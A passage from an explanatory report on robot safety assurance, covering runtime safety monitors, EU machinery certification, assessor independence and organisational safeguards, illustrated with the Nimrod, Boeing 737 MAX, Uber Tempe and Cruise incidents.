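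Shared power is easier to handle on a fixed arm because engineers can use spring-closed brakes that electricity holds open, so a power cut stops the arm. They can apply the same idea to signals by having the scanner send a continuous "all clear" and stopping the arm if that signal ceases. In another experiment, Nesti and colleagues' monitor checked whether the neural network's output arrived on time. A similar check on the arm would catch fault D if the added delay exceeded the deadline.

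### Monitors that stop work too often

False stops give workers a reason to bypass a monitor. If the arm completed a task every minute, a false-alarm rate of 35 percent would stop it 21 times an hour, and even 3 percent would stop it nearly twice an hour. None of these studies observed how workers responded, so it is unknown how often they would switch off such a monitor. Designers already make concessions to avoid false stops. Nesti and colleagues kept the rover's side zones small because larger ones would have stopped it repeatedly in a corridor only 2 m wide.

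One solution is to make the first response milder. As obstacles came closer, the rover's monitor limited it to 1.5 m/s, then to 1.0 m/s, and stopped it only when an obstacle was in the innermost zone. Another is to wait for confirmation. Ahmed and colleagues' monitor raises an alarm only after its score has stayed too high for several camera frames in a row. Waiting is risky when a person is approaching, because it adds to the arm's reaction time.

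*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that adding detectors may increase false alarms if the system acts on an alarm from any of them. In Römer and colleagues' figures, requiring both signs for an alarm cut false alarms from 95 to 35 percent, but the monitor then missed 9 percent of failures. Where a missed failure could injure someone, it is usually better to accept more stops and then reduce them by changing the work, for example by moving the trolley route away from the arm.

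### Harms that no simple rule describes

A household robot could hand a child a cup of boiling tea while moving slowly, touching nobody and obeying every distance limit. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) distinguishes monitors that check an explicit rule from those that use heuristics to detect errors that are hard to state formally. Heuristic monitors can cover more kinds of failure, but nobody can prove that they cover them all. The Sentinel monitor looks for erratic movement and lack of progress, and its developers acknowledge that these two categories may not include every failure.

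Detecting a problem is also not enough to determine how the robot should respond. Ahmed and colleagues' system, which writes a short diagnosis after an alarm, identified the right category for only 15 of 48 failures of one controller. A wrong diagnosis matters little if the robot always stops after an alarm, but it could be dangerous if the robot chooses a recovery action based on it.

Engineers can instead limit what the machine is able to do. Low speed and force reduce the damage from accidents that nobody listed, and a robot allowed to carry only certain objects cannot serve boiling tea. These limits are much easier to check than a definition of harm, but they also rule out some of the tasks people might want a household robot to do.

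### Machines that fall when they stop

The scanner works because the arm is safe once it has stopped. But a balancing humanoid that loses power may fall on the person the stop is meant to protect. ZDNet Korea reports that the experts writing an ISO safety standard for such machines group humanoids with other robots that need continuous control to stay upright.

The trusted controller has to keep these machines balanced. Nesti and colleagues demonstrated this on an upright pendulum on a motor-driven arm, which falls over if the motor stops correcting it. A neural network normally balanced the pendulum. When a hard push brought it close to falling, the monitor switched control to a simple formula that multiplies the measured error in each angle and speed by a fixed number. The formula steadied the pendulum, and the network then took over again. The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds because the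 pendulum can very quickly tip too far to recover.

A humanoid is much harder to protect this way. The pendulum's state is two angles and two speeds, and the researchers could estimate its recoverable region as a single ellipsoid. A humanoid has dozens of joints, and its feet repeatedly make and break contact with the floor. Its trusted controller would therefore be a substantial program that needed its own proof and testing, as well as working sensors, motors and power. Engineers could give this controller a backup battery and a simpler task, such as making the robot crouch or sit down before the power goes off. This would handle many software faults, but not a broken leg joint or a push too strong to recover from.

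The remaining protection is to keep people at a distance. A humanoid 1.5 m tall can hit someone about 1.5 m from its feet as it falls, or further away if it was walking. Keeping that space clear, or holding the robot up with an overhead support, does not depend on the robot's software, but both make it difficult for the robot to work beside people.

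## Independent audits and certification

The engineers who build the arm also measure its stopping time, choose the boundary and decide when they have enough evidence. An independent assessor checks this work before others rely on it. The assessor may be a colleague from another department, a testing company or a government inspector. In certification, the assessor also states in writing that the machine, or the way the company works, meets a particular standard or law.

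### From application to certificate

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, describes one such procedure in detail, called EU type-examination. The assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. If the maker of the example arm applied for an examination of the stopping function, it would go roughly as follows:

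1. *Scope.* The maker identifies the type of machine and its intended use, such as moving parts of up to 8 kg among people on foot. It may apply to only one notified body at a time, so it cannot collect opinions and keep the most favourable.
2. *Documents.* The assessor receives the risk assessment, drawings, circuit diagrams, design calculations, test reports, instructions for use and a list of the standards applied. Because the arm's safety depends on sensor data, the maker also describes what the camera system can and cannot do and how the team tested it.
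3. *Design.* The assessor checks whether the design meets the legal requirements. For the arm, this would include recalculating the boundary and the failure rate claimed for PL d.
4. *Specimen.* The assessor examines a real arm, confirms that it matches the documents, and tests it or has a laboratory do so.
5. *Decision.* The assessor writes a report and either issues a certificate, valid for at most five years, or refuses and gives detailed reasons.

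The regulation requires "appropriate" tests but does not specify how many, so the assessor has to choose a sample. If the arm has 200 safety requirements, one of which contains a fault, a random sample of 20 has a one in ten chance of including it. It is better to start with the worst hazards and follow each one from the risk assessment to the test result meant to show it is under control.

The maker has to include the source code in the technical file only if a national authority gives reasons for requesting it. An assessor who reads only the documents could therefore miss fault A, because the calculation sheet correctly gives 1.19 m. A test on the specimen would reveal the fault if the assessor checked the distance at which the program triggered the stop, which was 1.03 m.

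### How an assessor could find fault B

Recalculating the boundary does not expose fault B. The assessor puts the maker's figures into the formula, gets 1.19 m and finds no error. To find the fault, the assessor has to ask where the figures came from:

1. The calculation uses a stopping time of 0.3 s and refers to a test report.
2. The test report records ten stops from 1.0 m/s, with a payload of 0 kg.
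3. The instructions for use allow parts of up to 8 kg.
4. The assessor asks for stopping times at the rated load, with the arm at full speed and fully extended. The maker has none, so a technician measures them while the assessor watches. The longest is 0.5 s.
5. With 0.5 s in the formula, the boundary has to be at 1.61 m. The existing one is 0.42 m too close, and the assessor withholds the certificate.

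The maker can move the boundary or slow the arm down. If the loaded arm brakes at 2.0 m/s² whatever its speed, the existing boundary is sufficient as long as the arm carries parts at no more than 0.68 m/s.

The assessor needs no programming skill to do this and only has to compare the test conditions with the intended use. It works because the assessor obtains a new measurement. An assessor who accepted the maker's figure of 0.3 s would have repeated the maker's mistake, even if the two organisations were completely separate.

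The assessor will find fault C only if someone thinks of asking a person to crouch. Fault D arises after certification. The maker must tell the notified body about any modification that may affect the machine's conformity, but a team that believes an update is unrelated to stopping will not report it. The regulation also requires machines to identify their safety software and record changes to it, so an inspector could at least discover that the arm no longer runs the version the assessor examined.

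### What a certificate covers

A type-examination certificate names the notified body, the maker and the type of machine, and states that the type meets the legal requirements. It also lists the standards applied, the expiry date and any conditions. It need not include the test results, and the notified body may release its evaluation report only if the maker agrees. So a buyer may know that a robot arm passed but not what load it carried during the test.

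Many robot certificates refer to a standard instead of a law, and they can cover less of it than a headline suggests. In February 2026 the testing company SGS announced an "ISO 10218 cybersecurity certification" for a series of arms made by Dobot. The certification covers the cybersecurity requirements of ISO 10218-1:2025, such as access control and secure updates, and is not evidence about stopping distances. SGS also reported that its team had helped Dobot "refine product design", so SGS was partly responsible for the design it assessed.

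Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) describes a certificate closer to the example. The MR-1 works without a fence, detects nearby objects and can move at up to 10 m/s. SGS's Finnish subsidiary certified it to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, and Mantis says all the arm's safety functions reach PL d. The announcement does not give the edition of ISO 10218-1, although the 2011 and 2025 editions differ considerably. Part 1 covers only the arm, so whoever installs it still has to assess the finished cell, including the gripper, the parts and the routes people take. A cell built around a correctly certified arm could still contain fault B.

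### Products, processes and safety cases

Assessors may examine a machine, the way a company works, or the argument that a machine is safe. People call all three "audits", but each produces different evidence.

| Assessment | What the assessor examines | Example for the arm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product certification | A design and a specimen | Measure the stopping time at rated load | Later changes, and conditions nobody tested |
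| Process audit | Procedures, records and staff | Check that every stopping test records the load | A wrong result from a correctly followed procedure |
| Safety-case assessment | Claims, reasoning and evidence | Ask whether 0.3 s supports the claim that nobody can reach the moving arm | Hazards missing from the argument |

The Machinery Regulation allows a process audit as an alternative to type-examination. A notified body visits the company and assesses its quality system for design, manufacture and testing. At least one auditor must know the technology. A process audit can improve many products at once, but it gives weaker evidence about any one of them.

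UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is based on the safety case. It contains long lists of hazards and topics, and the developer must address each item or explain why it does not apply. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and leaves the choice of technology and tests to the developer. An independent assessor then checks whether the argument is complete and the evidence supports it. The assessor may work for the developer if the developer can justify that person's independence.

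UL 4600 also requires developers to keep checking the safety case after release, using measurements called safety performance indicators. For the arm, one indicator could be the time from detection to standstill, with an alarm if it exceeded 0.4 s. The alarm would reveal fault D at the first stop after the update.

### Waymo's audits

Waymo commissioned the German testing company TÜV SÜD to audit several of its programmes. Waymo (2025) describes audits of its safety-case programme and its remote assistance programme, in which people answer questions from cars in confusing situations. For the safety-case audit, the auditors read Waymo's policies for writing claims and choosing evidence, then interviewed staff to check that they followed these policies. They found that the programme followed an industry consortium's guidance and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases.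 For the remote assistance audit, they watched staff at work for several days and confirmed that the programme followed the same consortium's guidance.

The safety-case audit was a process audit, so it is evidence that Waymo has an orderly method for deciding whether its cars are safe, but not that each decision is right. The later recalls over school buses and closed freeway lanes do not contradict the audit, because the auditors did not certify how the cars behave in those situations.

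An earlier review of Waymo's work with the emergency services included tests of the cars themselves. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024) reports that TÜV SÜD took part in closed-course tests in which a car had to recognise officers' instructions and handle an accident scene. Waymo's later recall over a car that lost sight of an officer directing traffic shows that a few staged scenes can cover little of what happens on the road.

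Waymo also helped to shape the guidance that auditors use. In Waymo (2024), its head of safety best practices says the company has "spent years informing industry best practices". That is a sensible use of its experience, but it means that audits against this guidance partly test whether Waymo does what it already recommends. Its announcement of the 2025 audits mentions no shortcomings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the auditors found problems that Waymo then corrected.

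### How separate the assessor must be

IEC 61508 sets a minimum level of independence for whoever assesses a safety function. This minimum rises with the safety integrity level (SIL), and for SIL 2 and SIL 3 it also rises if the design is unusually complex or the developer has little experience with it.

| Target | Familiar design | New or unusually complex design |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Independent person | Independent person |
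| SIL 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| SIL 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

An independent person may belong to the same department but must have had no part in the work and no direct responsibility for it. The example arm needs PL d, which corresponds to SIL 2. Its learned detector is new technology, so another department should assess it, but the standard does not require an outside company.

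ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses four levels:

- I0 means that the check is recommended, and whoever does it must not be the author of the work.
- I1 makes a check by a different person compulsory.
- I2 requires someone from outside the team who does not report to the same direct superior.
- I3 requires someone independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

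ISO 26262 grades vehicle hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding level, and requires I3 independence for the functional safety assessment at ASIL D. An I3 assessor must be independent of the department responsible for the work in management, resources and release authority, but may still work for the carmaker. An employee knows the product better than an outside assessor and can follow it for years, but has more to lose from delaying its release.

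Both scales mainly concern the assessor's place in the organisation. They do not ensure that the assessor reads the evidence carefully or obtains any of it independently.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most probably touched a very hot, exposed part of an air duct.

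The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct was among those it had not properly assessed. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's project team did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without reading any of them.

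Haddon-Cave found that people had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway after more than 30 years in service, and they looked for documents to confirm this. QinetiQ was a separate organisation, which is the highest level of independence in IEC 61508, but that independence provided no assurance without an examination of the evidence. Counting the open hazards would have been enough to stop the sign-off.

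### Delegated certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It used only one sensor at a time. In both crashes a false reading activated it repeatedly, and the pilots lost control.

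The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can authorise a manufacturer's own employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf, and Boeing employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. During development, Boeing extended the aircraft's MCAS flight-control software to low-speed flight and increased how far it could move the tail in one activation, from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. Some FAA test pilots knew about it, but key certification engineers did not and had assessed the earlier version.

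In 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives reported a second gap. Boeing's analysis assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted activation within four seconds, but in one of the company's own simulator tests, a pilot had taken more than ten seconds and considered the result catastrophic. The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the responding employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure.

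Delegation is useful because the FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. Flying also became much safer during the decades in which the agency relied on manufacturers' staff, so the crashes do not prove that delegation always fails. In this case, nobody made sure that the Boeing employees who had the information told the FAA officials who had the authority about a critical change. A law passed in December 2020 kept delegation but required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems and prohibited interference with employees acting for the FAA.

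### Who pays, and who can stop a release

Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fee, which creates a conflict of interest. To limit this, assessors' pay may not depend on the number or results of their assessments, and they may not do consultancy that compromises their independence. A body that refuses a certificate must also inform the other notified bodies. These rules protect individual assessors from the conflict better than they protect the company that employs them, which still benefits when satisfied customers return.

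How auditors are paid can strongly affect what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other teams repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy. The auditors of these factories were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

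The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. It also measured emissions, which a second team can check with an instrument. Stopping times can be checked the same way, so a regulator could use the same method for robot arms by remeasuring a random sample. A judgement that a safety case is convincing would be harder to check.

An assessor's power depends on why the assessment takes place. If the law requires a certificate and the notified body refuses to issue one, the maker cannot sell the machine in the European Union, and it must stop selling the machine if the certificate is later withdrawn. An assessor under ISO 26262 can recommend rejection, but the carmaker's managers decide on the release. A company that commissions a voluntary audit can usually ignore the findings.

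### Do inspections reduce injuries?

No randomised study has compared injuries from certified and uncertified robots. The closest good evidence comes from government inspections of workplaces. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety agency had randomly selected for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected. The inspected workplaces afterwards had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs. The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales.

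Johnson, Levine and Toffel found a similar effect in a federal programme (*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, 2023). Each randomly assigned inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. They estimated that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect.

These studies are strong evidence that outside checks can reduce harm, but they support inspecting robot cells on the factory floor more directly than certifying robot software. The inspectors worked for the government, could impose fines and saw the workplace in use, whereas a notified body works for a fee and mostly sees documents and a specimen. Inspectors are also good at finding visible problems such as a missing guard, but fault A can be found only by measuring the right distance.

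### The European rules from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027. Most makers of robot arms will still not need an outside assessor, because robot arms are not on the regulation's list of machines that require one. The maker prepares the technical file, declares that the arm complies and attaches the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU law.

Learned safety systems are an exception. A notified body must assess any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and any such system built into a machine. The regulation does not define "self-evolving". *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a guide by the law firm Gowling WLG, takes the rule to cover all machine learning used for safety functions. A narrower reading, covering only systems that keep changing after the sale, fits the words better, and the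 regulation elsewhere refers to the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life. But this reading would exclude the example arm's detector, whose parameters stay fixed after training, even though fault C is just as dangerous in a fixed detector.

Under the narrower reading, whether the detector needs an outside assessment could depend on how the maker sells it. A detector built into the arm might not need one, but a separate device for detecting people is in another listed category. For that category, the maker can avoid an outside assessment only by following harmonised standards (European standards that the law recognises as a way of complying) that cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that none yet exist for AI under this regulation, so a notified body would probably have to assess a separate detector.

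Assessment is simpler if the scanner described earlier performs the safety function and the camera only helps the arm work efficiently. No one's safety then depends on the learned detector, so the assessor can concentrate on the scanner, which measures distance.

A late amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, changed the rules for AI but kept the starting date and the requirement for an outside assessor. It removed machinery from the direct scope of most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* instead requires the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

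Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves about two years without specific legal duties on matters such as training data. EUROGIP points out that the general safety requirements still apply in full. These include a rule that errors in control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, which would cover a detector that misses a crouching worker. But until the new requirements take effect, the assessor has no specific rule on how many crouching people the training images or tests should include.

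### Humanoids before their standard

Assessors of balancing robots have even less guidance. ISO approved work on a dedicated safety standard, ISO 25785-1, in May 2025. ZDNet Korea reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are writing it and aim to publish it around May 2028. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards.

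Until the standard appears, an assessor can use existing ones for the robot's motors, brakes and controls but must decide case by case what counts as an acceptable fall. In Europe, the maker of an industrial humanoid without a self-evolving safety system could declare compliance itself, because humanoids are not on the list either. A factory that wants to use one beside people can still set its own requirements before buying. It could ask an outside laboratory to cut the power while the robot is walking with its heaviest load and measure how far from its feet it can hit someone.

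## Organisational safeguards

An assessor may examine the arm once, but the company changes its software, tools and staff throughout the year. Between assessments, only the company's staff can notice that the arm brakes later than it used to. A safety management system sets out who must check for such changes, what they record and who can act on it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration divides a safety management system into four parts: policy, risk management, assurance (checking that the safeguards still work) and promotion (training and communication). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, used these four parts in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal crash.

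### The parts of a safety management system

The system names the person who must decide whether the remaining risk from each hazard is acceptable. If no one is named, the programmers can assume that the production engineers checked the arm's boundary, and the engineers can assume that the programmers did. Naming someone achieves little if that person lacks time, knowledge or the power to delay production. It can even do harm if the company judges that person by output, because every stop then counts against them.

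The hazard log records what could go wrong and what prevents it. An entry for the arm might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Arm moving at speed within reach of a person |
| Safeguard | Arm brakes when a person comes within 1.19 m |
| Assumptions | Reaction time at most 0.1 s, stopping time at most 0.3 s, walking speed at most 1.6 m/s |
| Evidence | Ten stops from 1.0 m/s, payload 0 kg |
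| Owner | Production engineer |
| Status | Open until a technician repeats the test with a loaded gripper |

The payload entry exposes fault B, but a log contains only hazards that somebody has thought of. People under pressure may close entries to meet a deadline. They may also leave entries open and carry on, as happened with the Nimrod.

Incident reports provide evidence that testing did not. A worker who feels the gripper brush her sleeve may have the only sign of fault A. She will probably stop reporting if nobody responds or if her supervisor blames her for standing there. Managers can easily misread a fall from 20 reports a month to five, which could mean that the floor is safer or that workers have given up on reporting. Reports also have to reach someone who can connect them, which AECL failed to arrange for the Therac-25.

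Authority to stop work lets an operator who sees a robot arm brake late shut it down without finding a manager. It fails if stopping costs the whole shift its bonus, because workers will then hesitate. It also fails if a supervisor restarts the arm before anyone has found the cause, so someone who is not responsible for that day's output should decide whether to restart it.

People who report problems need protection. A company can forbid retaliation, accept anonymous reports and let staff report to the board without going through their manager. Anonymity offers little protection in a small team where only one person measures stopping times, because a report about them would identify that person. The law often helps only after an employee has been dismissed and has to sue, and the machine stays in use in the meantime.

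### How change control catches fault D

Change control is a company's procedure for examining a change before it goes live. In fault D, an update adds 0.1 s to the arm's reaction time. Suppose the update is a new feature that records how many parts the arm has moved. If the question on the form is "Does this change affect safety?", the update's author will honestly answer no, and the update will go through.

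A better form asks what the update touches:

1. The programmer lists the computers, data links and shared files that the update uses. The new feature runs on the same computer as the stopping function.
2. The reviewer looks up that computer in the hazard log and finds the assumption that the reaction time is at most 0.1 s.
3. That entry requires a technician to measure the reaction time again, whatever the purpose of the update.
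4. The technician installs the update on a test arm, runs it at full production load and measures 0.2 s.
5. The company rejects the update, or moves the boundary from 1.19 m to 1.45 m and checks the new distance before release.

The programmer only has to know where the part-counting program runs. The hazard log links that location to stopping, so nobody in this sequence has to suspect that counting parts could delay the brakes.

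The procedure can still miss the delay. The technician may measure an idle arm, although the new feature slows the computer only when parts are moving. A manager may class the update as minor or urgent and skip the review. Five updates that each add 0.02 s also add up to the same 0.1 s, but each change looks harmless if the technician compares each version only with the previous one. The technician therefore has to compare each measurement with the limit in the specification.

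Changes to staffing and working practices need the same examination. If the company reroutes trolleys past the arm or removes the second person from the night shift, an assumption in the hazard log may no longer hold, even though the code is unchanged.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. NTSB investigators reconstructed the final seconds from the car's recordings:

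| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software changed this to an unknown object and treated it as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, then predicted that it would travel along the next lane |
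| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not track her steady movement across the road. It also could not assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk.

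Uber's engineers delayed emergency braking by one second because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not merely make it less severe. The engineers relied on the operator to act, but the software gave her no warning when the second began.

Removing the delay would not have been enough to prevent the collision. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, even with immediate braking within those limits, the car would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph. The errors in the four seconds before the delay mattered more. Uber later simulated the crash with revised software, which recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. That result is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation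 itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software drove. According to both companies, the two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, its factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in an independent test with a dummy and a bicycle, the car also stopped in time or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, agreed priorities for the brakes with Volvo and left the factory system on.

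### How Uber supervised its operators

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for nearly a third of the trip. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.

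People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and Uber had removed one safeguard against this. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber gave both jobs to one person after a tablet made the recording easier. The company called this an operational decision, and the change allowed it to put more cars on the road. Change control that covered staffing would have required someone to consider what else the second employee did, such as noticing hazards and discouraging the driver from looking at a phone.

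Uber also had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators who had broken the phone rules. They dismissed nine and retrained nine. Since a few checks had found this many violations, Uber should have looked for more.

Uber had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also performed the safety manager's duties, but had no experience in safety management. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its trainers prepared operators for people who crossed away from crosswalks. The company therefore knew about the hazard, but its software did not properly allow for it. A shared hazard log would have recorded both facts together. Managers might still have accepted the risk, but a named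 person would have had to take responsibility for that decision.

When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber again put two employees in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It created a separate safety department and let any employee report a concern and request a suspension of testing, though someone else could refuse the request. Uber expected the full safety management system to take four to five years. The NTSB judged that the changes began to address the deficiencies, but the cars were confined to a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, so there was almost no driving record against which to test the changes.

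### What Cruise left out of its report

In October 2023, staff at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, knew what had happened in a crash but did not properly tell the regulators. On 2 October in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Because it did not detect that she was underneath, it then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

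By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging, including some of those who would brief officials. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the briefings for Cruise and General Motors, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's findings in a regulatory filing. Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", expecting officials to notice the dragging and ask about it. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video fully, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Managers were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed Cruise's car for the first collision.

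Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although the agency required a description of what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on 3 October, the day it filed the report, but a further report ten days after the crash still omitted the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October.

Accounts of Cruise's intentions differ. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that leaders and employees had not deliberately misled regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2024). But in November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct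 or influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000 and set up a safety compliance programme under a three-year agreement, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. On the written report, the admission deserves more weight than the law firm's conclusion, because Quinn Emanuel worked for the companies under investigation and interviewed no regulators.

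Whatever the intention, the video was a single point of failure in the plan for the meetings. A hundred employees knew about the dragging, but they provided no backup because none of them had the job of telling each regulator about it in words. A company could prevent this by requiring one person to list the facts a regulator needs and another to confirm that the regulator has received them.

Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi*, suggests that Cruise could also have avoided the dragging by having the car wait for remote confirmation before moving after it hit a pedestrian. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), he traces the company's troubles to its handling of the crash as well as to the crash itself. Full disclosure matters for the rest of the fleet, because a regulator who hears only about the first impact has no reason to ask whether the other cars would also pull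 over with someone underneath.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claimed that it had dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with executives (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025).

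Gruendel alleges that he warned the chief executive and the chief engineer that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He says a malfunctioning robot cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls* gives the depth of the gash as a quarter of an inch, while Robotics and Automation News gives three-quarters. The latter also reports a claim that impact tests produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult's skull. Gruendel also says he prepared a safety plan for prospective investors and that the company "gutted" it in the month the investment round closed.

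Figure AI says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will disprove his allegations in court. Gruendel is seeking damages and a jury trial. As of late 2026, there appeared to be no public reports of a ruling, a settlement or a trial date.

A former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, made a similar claim in June 2026 about warnings over the company's chatbot, according to Mint's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired for raising safety concerns*. Two unproven lawsuits cannot show how often companies punish employees for such warnings, because employees who stay silent do not appear in court records and some who sue may have lost their jobs for other reasons.

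### The safety officer as a single point of failure

Suppose the company with the robot arm appoints one excellent safety officer. She keeps the hazard log, reviews every update and reads every incident report. Other employees may check less carefully because they expect her to find any problem. If she misunderstands the distance formula, leaves the company or is on holiday when an urgent update arrives, there is nobody else to catch the mistake or do her work.

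The safety officer is also a single point of failure if the chief executive can overrule or dismiss her, however competent she is. A second officer would cover her holidays and help catch misunderstandings. But if both report to the same executive, they would face the same pressure to release the arm and might give in together. This would be a common-cause failure, like two monitors failing because they share a power supply.

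The company can give her authority that does not depend on winning each argument. It could require her signature, or that of a trained deputy, before any update to the arm. It could also require the board's consent, with written reasons, before anyone dismisses her or overrules a safety objection. She would also need a way to reach the board or a regulator directly.

Such rules create a different problem if they make her the only person whose judgement counts. Operators still need authority to stop the arm, and someone outside her department has to check her work periodically. The rules can't guarantee that the board will listen, but they ensure that more than one person has to ignore a warning before the company can release the arm.

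### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people manage them. He had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small failures combined in a way the operators could not understand at the time.

Perrow identified two dangerous properties of systems. Interactive complexity means that components affect each other in ways nobody expects. Tight coupling means that one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack or time to intervene. A single arm with a separate scanner has little of either property, but both increase greatly when fifty arms share one computer and pass parts to each other. An extra safeguard may add complexity and so cause new accidents while preventing old ones.

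The conflict between the Volvo and Uber radars is an interaction of this kind. Uber responded by switching off a safeguard, which supports Perrow's warning about adding protective systems to a complicated machine. But Uber resolved the conflict after the crash, so complexity did not make it unavoidable.

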